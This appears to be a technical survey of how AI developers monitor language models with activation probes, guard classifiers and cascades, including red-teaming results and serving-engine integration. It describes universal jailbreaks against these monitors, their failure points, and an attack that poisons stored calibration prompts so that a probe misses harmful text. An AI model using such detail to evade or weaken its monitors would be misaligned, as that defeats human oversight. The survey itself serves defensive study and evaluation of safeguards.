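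Each model needs its own probe, because a probe's weights refer to particular directions in one model's activations and other models use different directions. Training a probe takes little compute. Kelp took about an hour on 9,000 examples, and SIREN took six hours on one graphics card. Developers can also reuse some training data across models. A Kelp detector for Qwen3-8B worked nearly as well when trained on answers from Qwen3-14B as on Qwen3-8B's own answers, but it worked less well when trained on answers from a Llama model.

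A greater danger is that the operator updates the model and keeps the old probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, changed the models in twelve ways, and tested the probes again without retraining them. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in only 2 per cent of the tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43 per cent, and fine-tuning on top of a quantised model in 54 per cent. Probes for private information degraded most, and probes that tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous degraded least.

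New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the activations. Duan found an easier repair, which runs unlabelled text through both versions of the model and fits a map between their activations. It succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, where success meant recovering half the lost AUC or raising the AUC above 0.70.

AUC can also hide a change in the false-alarm rate. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and AUC stay the same, but more harmless texts cross a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested for this in 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts and kept it fixed after the update. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell to half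 or less in one. The largest increase was from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. AUC changed by less than 0.006 in all of these cases.

Duan's type of repair doesn't reliably solve this. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, and the false-alarm rate stayed more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases with one and in 13 with the other. A simpler method worked better, in which the operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold to the level that 1 per cent of them reach. This needs no new labels, and it brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases in the first half of the study.

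The stored prompts then need to be protected from tampering. If an attacker replaces ten of 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones that score very high, those ten become the top 1 per cent, and the new threshold falls among their scores. In Shire and Kim's test, a probe reset in this way flagged at most 1.7 per cent of harmful prompts.

### Models whose activations are out of reach

Only the host can put a probe on a closed model, but an API customer could run a small open model on the same text and probe its activations instead. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) raises this possibility for agents, which can be attacked through instructions hidden in the web pages or files they read. Its probes on Qwen3-8B still separated attacks from harmless content almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.999, after another language model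 rewrote the attacks to get past the agent's defences. The paper also cites evidence that such probes can learn accidental features of a data set instead of the attack, and finds that larger training sets help.

Reading a second model's activations loses a probe's main saving, because the customer has to pay for another forward pass over all the text, but the customer controls when that model changes. An update to the closed model can still change the kind of text the second model receives, but it can't change the activations that a given text produces there or the threshold that depends on them.

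## Combining a cheap check with an expensive one, 2025 to 2026

A probe takes almost no compute to run, but a good guard model usually makes fewer mistakes. An operator can run the probe on all traffic and send only the suspicious cases to the guard model, an arrangement usually called a cascade. Kramár and colleagues trace it to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images, where a first layer that needed little computation quickly rejected most negative examples and left the heavier computation for ambiguous ones. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a cascade around a language model, though its first system had neither a cascade nor a probe.

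### Two classifiers and a constitution

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described two classifiers that guard a Claude model against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The input classifier classifies the prompt, and the output classifier scores the answer at every token. Both are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for this task.

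The constitution is a list, in ordinary language, of forbidden and permitted content. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals, for example, and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic turned the list into training data as follows:

1. A language model without safety training wrote questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
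2. Another language model removed refusals that had slipped in.
3. Software produced variants of each example, such as translations and paraphrases.
4. A language model added simulated attacks, and outside contractors supplied ordinary harmless material.

To cover a new danger, the developers edit the list and run the procedure again.

The output classifier learns from one label per answer, y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. With pₜ for the classifier's score after t tokens, training minimises

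L = λ L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. The score at every position is trained to match the label of the whole answer, so it is a forecast of that label, like StreamGuard's score.

In use, a single score above the threshold ends the answer, and no later score can bring it back. Sharma and colleagues wanted training to reflect this, so they gradually replaced each token's own score sₜ with the highest score so far:

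pₜ = (1 − ω) sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because then only the highest-scoring token receives a correction.

### The red-teaming result and the deployable system

Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. About 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417).

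None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, although nine answered more than six at that level. No report answered more than five in detail similar to an unguarded model's.

One report did look like a complete success at first. The investigation found that the output classifier had worked, but the delivery software had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the text.

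Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because, in their view, a novice would gain much from a model only if it reliably gave detailed, correct answers to the great majority of their questions. To illustrate what the red-teaming result could mean in practice, they use a simple model of a project with many steps, all of which have to succeed. They assume that a person completes a step 95 per cent of the time with fully detailed help and 50 per cent of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they also assume that an attacker gets full detail for 60 per cent of the steps and half for the rest. The chance of completing one step is then

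0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For 20 steps, that gives 0.77²⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for someone with an unguarded model. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which would not hold for someone with a universal jailbreak, who could get full detail at every step.

The system that withstood the red-teamers refused about 44 per cent of Claude.ai traffic, too much for use in a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with many more categories of harmless content and new thresholds. They tested it with automated attacks rather than human red-teamers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary from Anthropic, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of these attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

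The practical version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The first figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. This version also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the full list from the red-teaming exercise, the system refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

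The cost figure is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices per token. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. About 97 per cent of the tokens the two classifiers processed were therefore in prompts, and scoring the answer token by token added very little to the cost. A probe avoids most of this cost because the protected model processes the prompt anyway.

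A streaming check can also flag a harmful answer too late. To test for this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to automated attacks and cut each one where the output classifier would have stopped it. The system blocked 96.7 per cent of the attacks, and in 1.17 per cent of all attempts the text before the cut was already harmful.

No classifier of this kind stops every attack. According to Anthropic's summary, participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation, presumably in a different contest from the one in the 2025 paper.

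### Reading the answer together with its prompt

Further testing by Anthropic found more weaknesses in the two-classifier design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with an exchange classifier, which processes the prompt and the answer together. A sentence like "Yes, that amount is enough" can't be judged without the question. The exchange classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then reassesses the exchange as each new batch of tokens arrives, using a cache to avoid reprocessing the conversation.

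The change needed no new kind of training, because Anthropic's existing input classifiers worked well when they were given the answer as well as the prompt. But the exchange classifier used 50 per cent more compute than the two separate classifiers, because a model the size of Claude Haiku now processed the answers instead of a smaller model.

Cunningham and colleagues brought the cost down with a cascade. A first-stage classifier, about a third as expensive as the second, reads every exchange. If it flags one, the second stage reads that exchange too and decides. With c₁ and c₂ for the cost of running each stage on all traffic and e for the share of traffic that the first stage escalates:

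cost = c₁ + e × c₂

The first stage escalated about 10 per cent of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, total compute is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of this, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. A more selective first stage would save at most about 0.1, because the first stage uses 0.33 even if it escalates nothing. Any larger saving has to come from a first stage that uses less compute.

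The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and a more efficient pipeline account for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The formula predicts 2.3, so the published sizes and rates must be approximate.

A cascade can lose accuracy because the second stage checks only what the first flags. If each stage catches 95 per cent of attacks and their misses are unrelated, the two together catch only about 90 per cent. A low threshold in the first stage reduces this loss. A false alarm there uses a little more computation but doesn't produce a refusal, so the operator can tolerate many of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data.

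### Training a probe for the first stage

The final version replaces the first-stage classifier with a linear probe. The probe reads the activations of every layer of the protected model, joined into one long vector ψₜ for each token, and computes a raw score zₜ = w · ψₜ + b. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the scores over 16 tokens prevents one odd token from stopping an answer. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +20, z̄ is −2.5, which corresponds to a harm probability of 8 per cent. Averaging also causes a short delay. When a text switches from tokens that score −4 to tokens that score +4, the average turns positive only at the ninth harmful token. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

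The probe's training data has one label per exchange, and ordinary cross-entropy handles such labels badly. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and then one becomes harmful while the other doesn't. At every token of the shared paragraph the probe sees identical activations, but one copy has the label 1 and the other 0. The combined penalty for a score p is

−log p − log(1 − p)

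This is lowest at p = 0.5, so the probe learns to give a harmless paragraph a harm score of 50 per cent. That score is correct as a forecast, but it is likely to cause false alarms in a probe that should react only when harm appears.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each position its own weight in the loss:

L = Σₜ wₜ BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ / τ)

The weights are a softmax over the probe's scores, with the temperature τ set to 1. Positions that the probe scores as harmful get large weights, and positions that it scores as harmless get very small ones. In an invented harmful exchange with four positions, the averaged scores are −4, −4, 4 and 4. In an invented harmless exchange of the same length, with a false alarm at the third position, they are −4, −4, 4 and −4.

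| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, after a harmless opening | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | 1.02 | 4.01 |

Equal weights penalize the probe heavily for correctly rating the opening of the first exchange as harmless, and less for the false alarm in the second. Softmax weights reverse this, which suits a streaming check because one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

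Anthropic's probe is therefore trained to detect harm, whereas its 2025 output classifier was trained to forecast it. The classifier's training target for a suspicious opening was the label of the complete answer. The probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring such an opening as harmless, as long as it flags the answer later.

During generation, the software replaces the 16-token window with a running average like the one in Anthropic's 2025 probes, so it stores only the latest average for each answer instead of the last 16 scores. Cunningham and colleagues did not try the running average in training because the window worked well and was easy to implement.

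The paper's example is a model with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A probe on all layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. Even if the model had twice as many layers and activations twice as long, the probe would need about 5,000 times fewer operations than the classifier.

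### How the two stages decide together

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had left out of the training data. They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The probe missed about 1.4 per cent of the attacks. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse.

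These figures may overstate how well all the detectors work, because an attack counted as blocked even if the detector flagged it only after the harmful part of the answer.

The probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either alone. Their scores on the attacks were less correlated than those of the two text-based classifiers, so one often noticed what the other missed. In the production system, the second stage therefore doesn't simply overrule the first. If the probe's score crosses its threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange, and the software combines both raw scores:

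final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, or a probability of about 66 per cent. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a slightly negative classifier score. In FreoStream, by contrast, the second model can cancel any flag.

The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of real traffic. With its own cost close to zero, the cascade costs

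0 + 0.055 × c₂

This is about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on all traffic. The result agrees with the published totals. If the 2025 design uses 100 units of compute, the earlier cascade used 27.8, of which 23 per cent, or 6.4, went to running the second stage on a tenth of the traffic. Running that stage on all traffic would use 64 units, and 5.5 per cent of that is 3.5, the figure Cunningham and colleagues report for the production system.

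In its summary, Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1 per cent for traffic to Claude Opus 4. This is consistent with 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 per cent overhead, which is about 0.8 per cent.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues ran a red-teaming campaign against each of the four designs, using eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table below shows 95 per cent Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts.

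| System | Relative compute | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

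The compute required has undoubtedly fallen, but the improvement in robustness is less certain, because the last system's rate is based on a single failure and its interval overlaps the first system's almost completely. If the two were equally robust, a gap at least this large in the last system's favour would occur about 15 per cent of the time.

The evidence is better for reading the prompt and answer together, as all three newer systems do. Combined, they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000. If there were no real difference, a result that good would occur by chance about 4 or 5 per cent of the time. That estimate is somewhat optimistic because attempts by the same person are not independent.

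The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped the attackers, so they are unlikely to explain the lower failure rates. The systems also guarded different Claude models, except that the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both guarded Claude Opus 4.

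Red-teamers still found some weaknesses in every system. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and its one serious failure took 30 hours to find. Nobody had directly attacked Anthropic's 2025 probes, and these results partly address the resulting doubt about them. Getting past both a probe and a text classifier doesn't seem to be any easier for an attacker than before.

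The refusal rates are harder to interpret because they come from different systems. The older design refuses 0.073 per cent of traffic in the 2026 paper, whereas Sharma and colleagues had reported 0.38 per cent. The 2026 paper doesn't explain the difference. The 0.073 per cent figure is for a reimplementation with a smaller output classifier and a threshold that allowed 0.1 per cent refusals on WildChat. The 2025 thresholds had allowed up to half a percentage point of additional refusals on WildChat's longer conversations and up to 5 per cent on its single questions. The stricter limit is probably the main reason for the lower rate, especially since the reimplementation covered all four kinds of weapon instead of one, and wider coverage would tend to raise the rate.

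Anthropic's summary describes the production system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the original. The drop is only about a third when compared with the reimplementation, and the two-stage cascade without a probe refused even less.

The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. It includes every query the system would have refused, some of them presumably harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be lower. Of every 2,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 110 to the classifier, and the system flagged one.

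### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar structure with a different first stage, a fast classifier that tests only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model assigns the content to a category of biological threat, which determines whether the user may see it. The monitor runs on all traffic to the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and checks user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

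The topic of a conversation is easier to recognise than its danger. But a topic filter also escalates every biology student's homework, so its second stage has more harmless material to read than one behind a probe trained to detect harm. OpenAI doesn't publish the escalation rate, which would be needed to compare costs. It does publish the accuracy of each tier:

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision | F1 |
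|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% | 83.4 |
| Reasoning monitor | Find dangerous content within biology | 83.8% | 64.7% | 73.0 |

Multiplying the two recall figures gives about 80 per cent for the whole cascade. This estimate is rough because the tiers had different test sets, and the second tier's set consisted of deliberately hard cases, including attacks that an earlier version had missed. About a third of what the reasoning monitor flagged was acceptable. OpenAI tolerated these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous content.

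Nineteen red-teamers with doctorates in biology also tested this system and reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours. Three of the reports contained specific information of practical use, and OpenAI concluded that the monitor would have blocked all three. The UK's AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer, which OpenAI was fixing when it published the card.

In March 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking described the same two tiers for cybersecurity, the second of which is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. A topic filter may save less computation here, because ordinary programming often touches on security and could trigger the second tier.

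By September 2026, OpenAI was also using probes, which are classifiers that read the model's activations. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the first tier combines probes with text-based topic classifiers, and a flag from any classifier sends the conversation to the reasoning monitor. OpenAI trains the probes separately for each model.

In higher-risk uses, the software also stops sending text to the user when the activation classifiers detect signs that the model may be about to write something harmful. A separate check then examines the content. The stream resumes if the check finds nothing and ends if it confirms the harm. Only readers with a flagged answer have to wait. If the check took two seconds and 5.5 per cent of answers triggered it, the rate in Anthropic's traffic, the average delay would be 0.11 seconds. Harmful text that doesn't trigger the activation classifiers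 still reaches the reader before any slower check can stop it.

This design depends on a probe that reacts at the right moment. When a probe is trained with one label for a whole turn or conversation, a developer can't easily tell whether it distinguishes a harmful request from the harmless reply that follows. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), published in November, criticises both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's work on this point, and instead trains and tests its probe on exactly where in an interaction the harm occurs.

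## Running a check inside the serving engine, 2023 to 2026

A serving engine, the program that runs a model for all its users, computes the next token for dozens of requests in the same forward pass. This saves a lot of money but makes a probe harder to build, because activations from different users lie side by side in memory and a delay for one user can hold up everyone else.

### How an engine shares each step

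Early engines such as FasterTransformer ran each batch of requests until every answer was complete. If one user wanted an essay and seven wanted a sentence, seven places were idle most of the time. Orca, a research system from 2022, uses continuous batching, which updates the batch after every step so that finished requests leave and waiting ones take their places. The gain comes almost entirely from decode steps. In *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2024) ran Mistral-7B on one A100 graphics card. Decode throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of requests, while prefill throughput hardly rose, because a single prompt already kept the processor busy.

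Memory then limits the size of the batch. Older engines reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest answer a request might need. For Meta's 13-billion-parameter OPT model, that came to 1.6 gigabytes per request, however short the answer. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that only 20 to 38 per cent of the cache memory in these engines actually held keys and values. Their method, PagedAttention, divides the KV cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory and assigns new blocks as an answer grows, the same way operating systems manage memory. The engine they built on it, vLLM, had two to four times the throughput of its predecessors at the same latency.

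Several requests can also share blocks. If two prompts begin with the same long instructions, the engine can reuse the stored keys and values and skip those tokens in the second prefill. The second request then has no new activations for those tokens, so a probe that needs them has to store its results with the blocks, or the host has to switch off reuse.

Long prompts also held up all the answers in progress, sometimes for several seconds, because Orca and the early vLLM ran a new prompt's prefill as soon as they had memory for it. Agrawal and colleagues' scheduler, Sarathi-Serve, splits the prompt into pieces and adds one piece to each decode step, an idea from an earlier paper, *SARATHI* (2023). It handled 2.6 times as many Mistral-7B requests as vLLM within the same latency limits. With Sarathi-Serve, a probe receives the prompt's activations in pieces, and its result for the prompt isn't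 final until the last piece arrives.

### Matching activations to requests

In each layer, vLLM processes a single table with one row for every token in the current step. Nothing in the table shows which request a row belongs to. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes a software library, released in November, that works this out from the engine's schedule. Suppose a step contains three requests:

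| Request | Prompt length | Tokens already processed | Tokens in this step | Rows | What the rows hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | Third token of the answer |
| B | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2–5 | Prompt tokens 5 to 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | First token of the answer |

If A then ends, B's last two prompt tokens move into rows 1 and 2 of the next step, and C moves to row 3. A probe that still treated row 1 as A's would score B's prompt. The library therefore repeats the calculation at every step. It adds the row's place within the piece to the number of tokens already processed, and treats the row as part of the answer if the sum exceeds the prompt length.

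A program that copies the right row can still get the wrong numbers. In Llama-type models, vLLM saves time by postponing the last addition in each layer and combining it with the start of the next layer. The layer's first output therefore contains only the feed-forward block's contribution instead of the running sum, and a probe trained on the sum would produce meaningless scores without an error message. Khatri's library adds the missing part back, and its release test requires the result to match an ordinary run in the Transformers library to within 0.1 per cent.

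Engines also save time by recording the GPU operations of a decode step once, as a CUDA graph, and replaying them. Python code attached to a layer doesn't run during a replay. Khatri's library needs vLLM to run without these recordings, which makes short decode steps slower. vLLM's interface for logits processors gives access only to the final logits, so it can't replace code attached to a layer.

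### When the processor waits for a verdict

Suppose an engine completes a step for 64 requests every 20 milliseconds, generating 3,200 tokens per second. If one request has a check that takes 100 milliseconds per token, and the engine waits for each verdict, every step takes 120 milliseconds and total output falls to 533 tokens per second. The check applies to only one request, but the other 63 users also get their text at a sixth of the normal speed. Khatri's library issues a warning about this when a developer uses a blocking check with vLLM.

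A service can withhold text without stopping the processor. The engine starts the next step while the check runs, and the software that delivers the text holds back only the answer being checked. If the check finds the answer unsafe, the engine has wasted a few tokens on that one answer.

This works only if the check keeps up with the model. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe on GPT-2, running on a laptop. The probe took 100 milliseconds per activation, while the model took about 47 milliseconds per token. When the software discarded activations that didn't fit into the probe's queue, the model generated text at almost normal speed, but the probe processed only about half of the activations. When the software waited for the probe instead, the probe processed all 1,008 activations, and the model slowed from 21.3 to 9.9 tokens per second.

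Developers can also set a time limit and choose whether generation continues or stops when the probe exceeds it. After five timeouts or errors in a row, the library switches the probe to its default mode, in which, according to Khatri, the engine waits until the probe finishes. This would remove the limit from the probes that keep exceeding it, so the limit is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

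A flag doesn't stop the model immediately either. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model writes at least one more token, and a few more under heavy load. Those tokens do no harm if the delivery software discards them, but Anthropic's software failed to do this in the company's first red-teaming exercise.

*Trust The Typical* checks text outside the forward pass, at the point where vLLM turns finished tokens into text. The check runs in a separate process from the engine's core and evaluates several requests together.

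### Speculative decoding

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, found a way to get several tokens from one pass of a large model. By 2024, the method was a standard part of serving engines. It works as follows:

1. A much smaller draft model writes the next few tokens, for example four.
2. The large model processes all four in a single pass, much as it processes a prompt. This gives its own probabilities for each of the four positions and for the one after them.
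3. The software goes through the drafted tokens in order. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the remaining drafts and draws a replacement. Each candidate's chance is proportional to p − q, or zero if that is negative. If it accepts all four drafts, it draws a fifth token from the large model's probabilities.

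Each pass therefore produces between one and five tokens. The replacement rule keeps the output distribution exactly as it was. The table shows this for the word after "Shakespeare was a", with the large model's probabilities at temperature 1 and an invented draft model:

| Candidate | Large model, p | Draft model, q | Drafted and accepted | Drawn as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
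| " great" | 62.1% | 50% | 50.0% | 12.1% | 62.1% |
| " writer" | 22.9% | 40% | 22.9% | 0 | 22.9% |
| " poet" | 13.9% | 10% | 10.0% | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| " banana" | 1.1% | 0 | 0 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The draft model suggests " writer" too often, and the software rejects just enough of those drafts to correct this. A poor draft model makes generation slower but doesn't change its distribution. With α for the average acceptance rate and γ for the number of drafted tokens, and assuming independent acceptances, one pass produces on average

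(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) tokens.

In the example, α is 0.829, so drafting four tokens at a time gives about 3.6 tokens per pass. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights.

This removes most of a probe's usual one-step lag. The large model has already computed activations for the drafted tokens when the software accepts them, so the probe can score them immediately. Only the last token of each burst, which is either the replacement or the extra one, has to wait for the next pass.

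The probe must not use the activations of rejected draft tokens, or it could stop an answer because of a word that was never in it. If the probe has a memory, such as a running average, including a rejected token would also distort later scores. The software should therefore update the memory only with tokens that have already been accepted. It should also score each burst of tokens in order, so that it can release the ones before a flagged token.

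Logits processors need similar care. Leviathan and colleagues point out that their method works with any adjusted distribution, such as top-k sampling, as long as the adjustment comes before the comparison. That includes a ban or a format mask, but a ban can cause more drafted tokens to be rejected. In the example, banning " writer" in the large model alone lowers the acceptance rate from 83 to 60 per cent, while banning it in both models raises the rate to 97 per cent. A grammar parser also has to follow the drafted tokens to compute each mask, and go back when the software rejects one.

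vLLM supports this combination for logits processors. For probes, the published work is thinner. The row-matching procedure in *Undercurrent* has no step that removes rejected drafts, and *PGuard* reports no test with speculative decoding.

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) does follow the rule, and builds its check from the draft model. Qwen3.5, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Preview and some other recent models come with a small built-in draft module. In Qwen3.5 this module is a single transformer layer that combines the large model's last activation with the embedding of the next token. Zhang and colleagues replace that embedding with a trained vector and apply a linear classifier to the result. The check runs only on text that has passed verification. It can attend to all the earlier text because the module already keeps a KV cache. The software then discards the check's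 cache entries so that they don't affect later drafts.

On Qwen3.5-27B, this check was 91 to 92 per cent accurate at recognising user messages that contradicted an operator's instructions. A probe on the last token alone reached 82 per cent, and a version of Google DeepMind's probe design, which reads every token, reached 93.5 per cent. At judging the safety of multilingual prompts, the check matched or beat two guard models with 8 billion weights. None of the four tasks Zhang and colleagues tested involved stopping a harmful answer partway.

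### Text diffusion models

Speculative decoding still produces text from left to right, but text diffusion models start with a row of masked positions and fill in many of them at once over a series of steps. *Efficient Diffusion LLMs via Temporal-Spatial Parallel Decoding and Confidence Extrapolation* (2026) notes that many tokens reach their final values well before the last step, though at different times. The end of a sentence may therefore be final while its beginning is still changing. A model could generate "ten grams of" first and only later fill in the word that makes the sentence harmful or harmless, possibly at an earlier position.

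This removes the fixed prefix that streaming checks rely on. A guard for unfinished answers is trained on text that is complete up to some point and has nothing after it. A probe's reading for one position can also change at every step, because the tokens on both sides of it change. Some newer models make checking easier by generating text in blocks. *Learning to Couple* (2026) tests two of them, LLaDA-2.0 and SDAR. A service could check each finished block as it would a chunk of ordinary text. Within a block, a check would have to judge a partly masked draft, which the guards described so far are not trained to do.

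### PGuard's design

Alibaba's *PGuard*, from November 2026, is the most detailed published account of a probe built for a serving engine. The probe runs in SGLang, an engine similar to vLLM, and a vLLM version is in development. For most of the tested models, it reads the running sum at three layers, such as layers 20, 24 and 28 of Qwen3.5-9B. The team chooses the layers separately for each model in a preliminary round of training. At each token, a small learned function scores the three activations, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the probe uses the weighted average of the activations, x.

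There are three versions, which differ in how they carry evidence from one token to the next:

- The stateless version classifies each x on its own.
- The averaging version keeps several running averages of the activations, some of which forget quickly and others slowly. With h for the new activation, m for an average and λ for its length in tokens, the update is m ← αh + (1 − α)m, where α = 1 − e^(−1/λ). For λ = 10, α is about 0.095, and a token's influence drops to 37 per cent after ten more tokens. An attention step then combines the averages with x.
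- The recurrent version keeps one vector and uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that decides at each token how much of the old vector to replace. A summary of the prompt provides the starting value.

The output is a set of risk scores for 29 categories, such as drug crimes and malicious code, each with its own threshold. SGLang returns the scores along with the tokens.

PGuard's operator can choose an interval p so that the classifier runs only at every p-th token. The averaging and recurrent versions still update their memory at every token, so each score takes the whole answer so far into account. The accuracy tests used p = 10. At that interval, the next score may come nine steps after a token is generated, or about 0.2 seconds later at 50 tokens a second.

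SGLang records the model and the probe as a single GPU program and replays all of it at each step, which makes the classifier hard to skip. The team therefore split the recording in two. The first part contains the model and the memory update and runs at every step. The second contains the classifier and runs only when a score is due.

Moving scores from the graphics card to the main processor caused another delay, because the processor can't issue the next step's operations while it waits for them. PGuard copies the scores in the background, and the engine collects them when it would have paused anyway. For the recurrent version on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest model tested, this change reduced the loss in output speed from 3.2 to 1.3 per cent, and skipping the classifier reduced it to 0.9 per cent.

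During prefill, the software can update a running average across a whole piece of a long prompt with one matrix multiplication, because the weight of each earlier token in the average is known in advance. Updating it token by token would lose the benefit of processing the prompt in parallel. If several graphics cards share the model, each also scores a different part of the prompt, and they then exchange only their highest scores.

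### PGuard's accuracy

The PGuard team compared PGuard with separate guard models on six sets of prompts and eight sets of answers. The last column shows how often each guard flagged harmless answers to prompts that look dangerous, averaged over two collections.

| Guard | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard, recurrent, on Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6 | 86.0 | 4.4% |
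| PGuard, averaging, on Qwen3-8B | 82.7 | 85.8 | 4.5% |
| PGuard, stateless, on Qwen3-8B | 82.4 | 81.5 | 7.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 83.4 | 83.0 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.4 | 86.6 | 1.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 83.3 | 88.1 | 1.0% |

On prompts, PGuard matches the best separate guards. On answers, it trails Qwen3Guard slightly and YuFeng-XGuard, which writes out its reasoning, by two points. It also trails YuFeng-XGuard on jailbreak prompts, 94.6 to 97.2 for its best version. PGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream on answers depends on one data set, S-Eval, which several members of the PGuard team helped create. Without S-Eval, PGuard's recurrent version averages 85.7 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 85.8.

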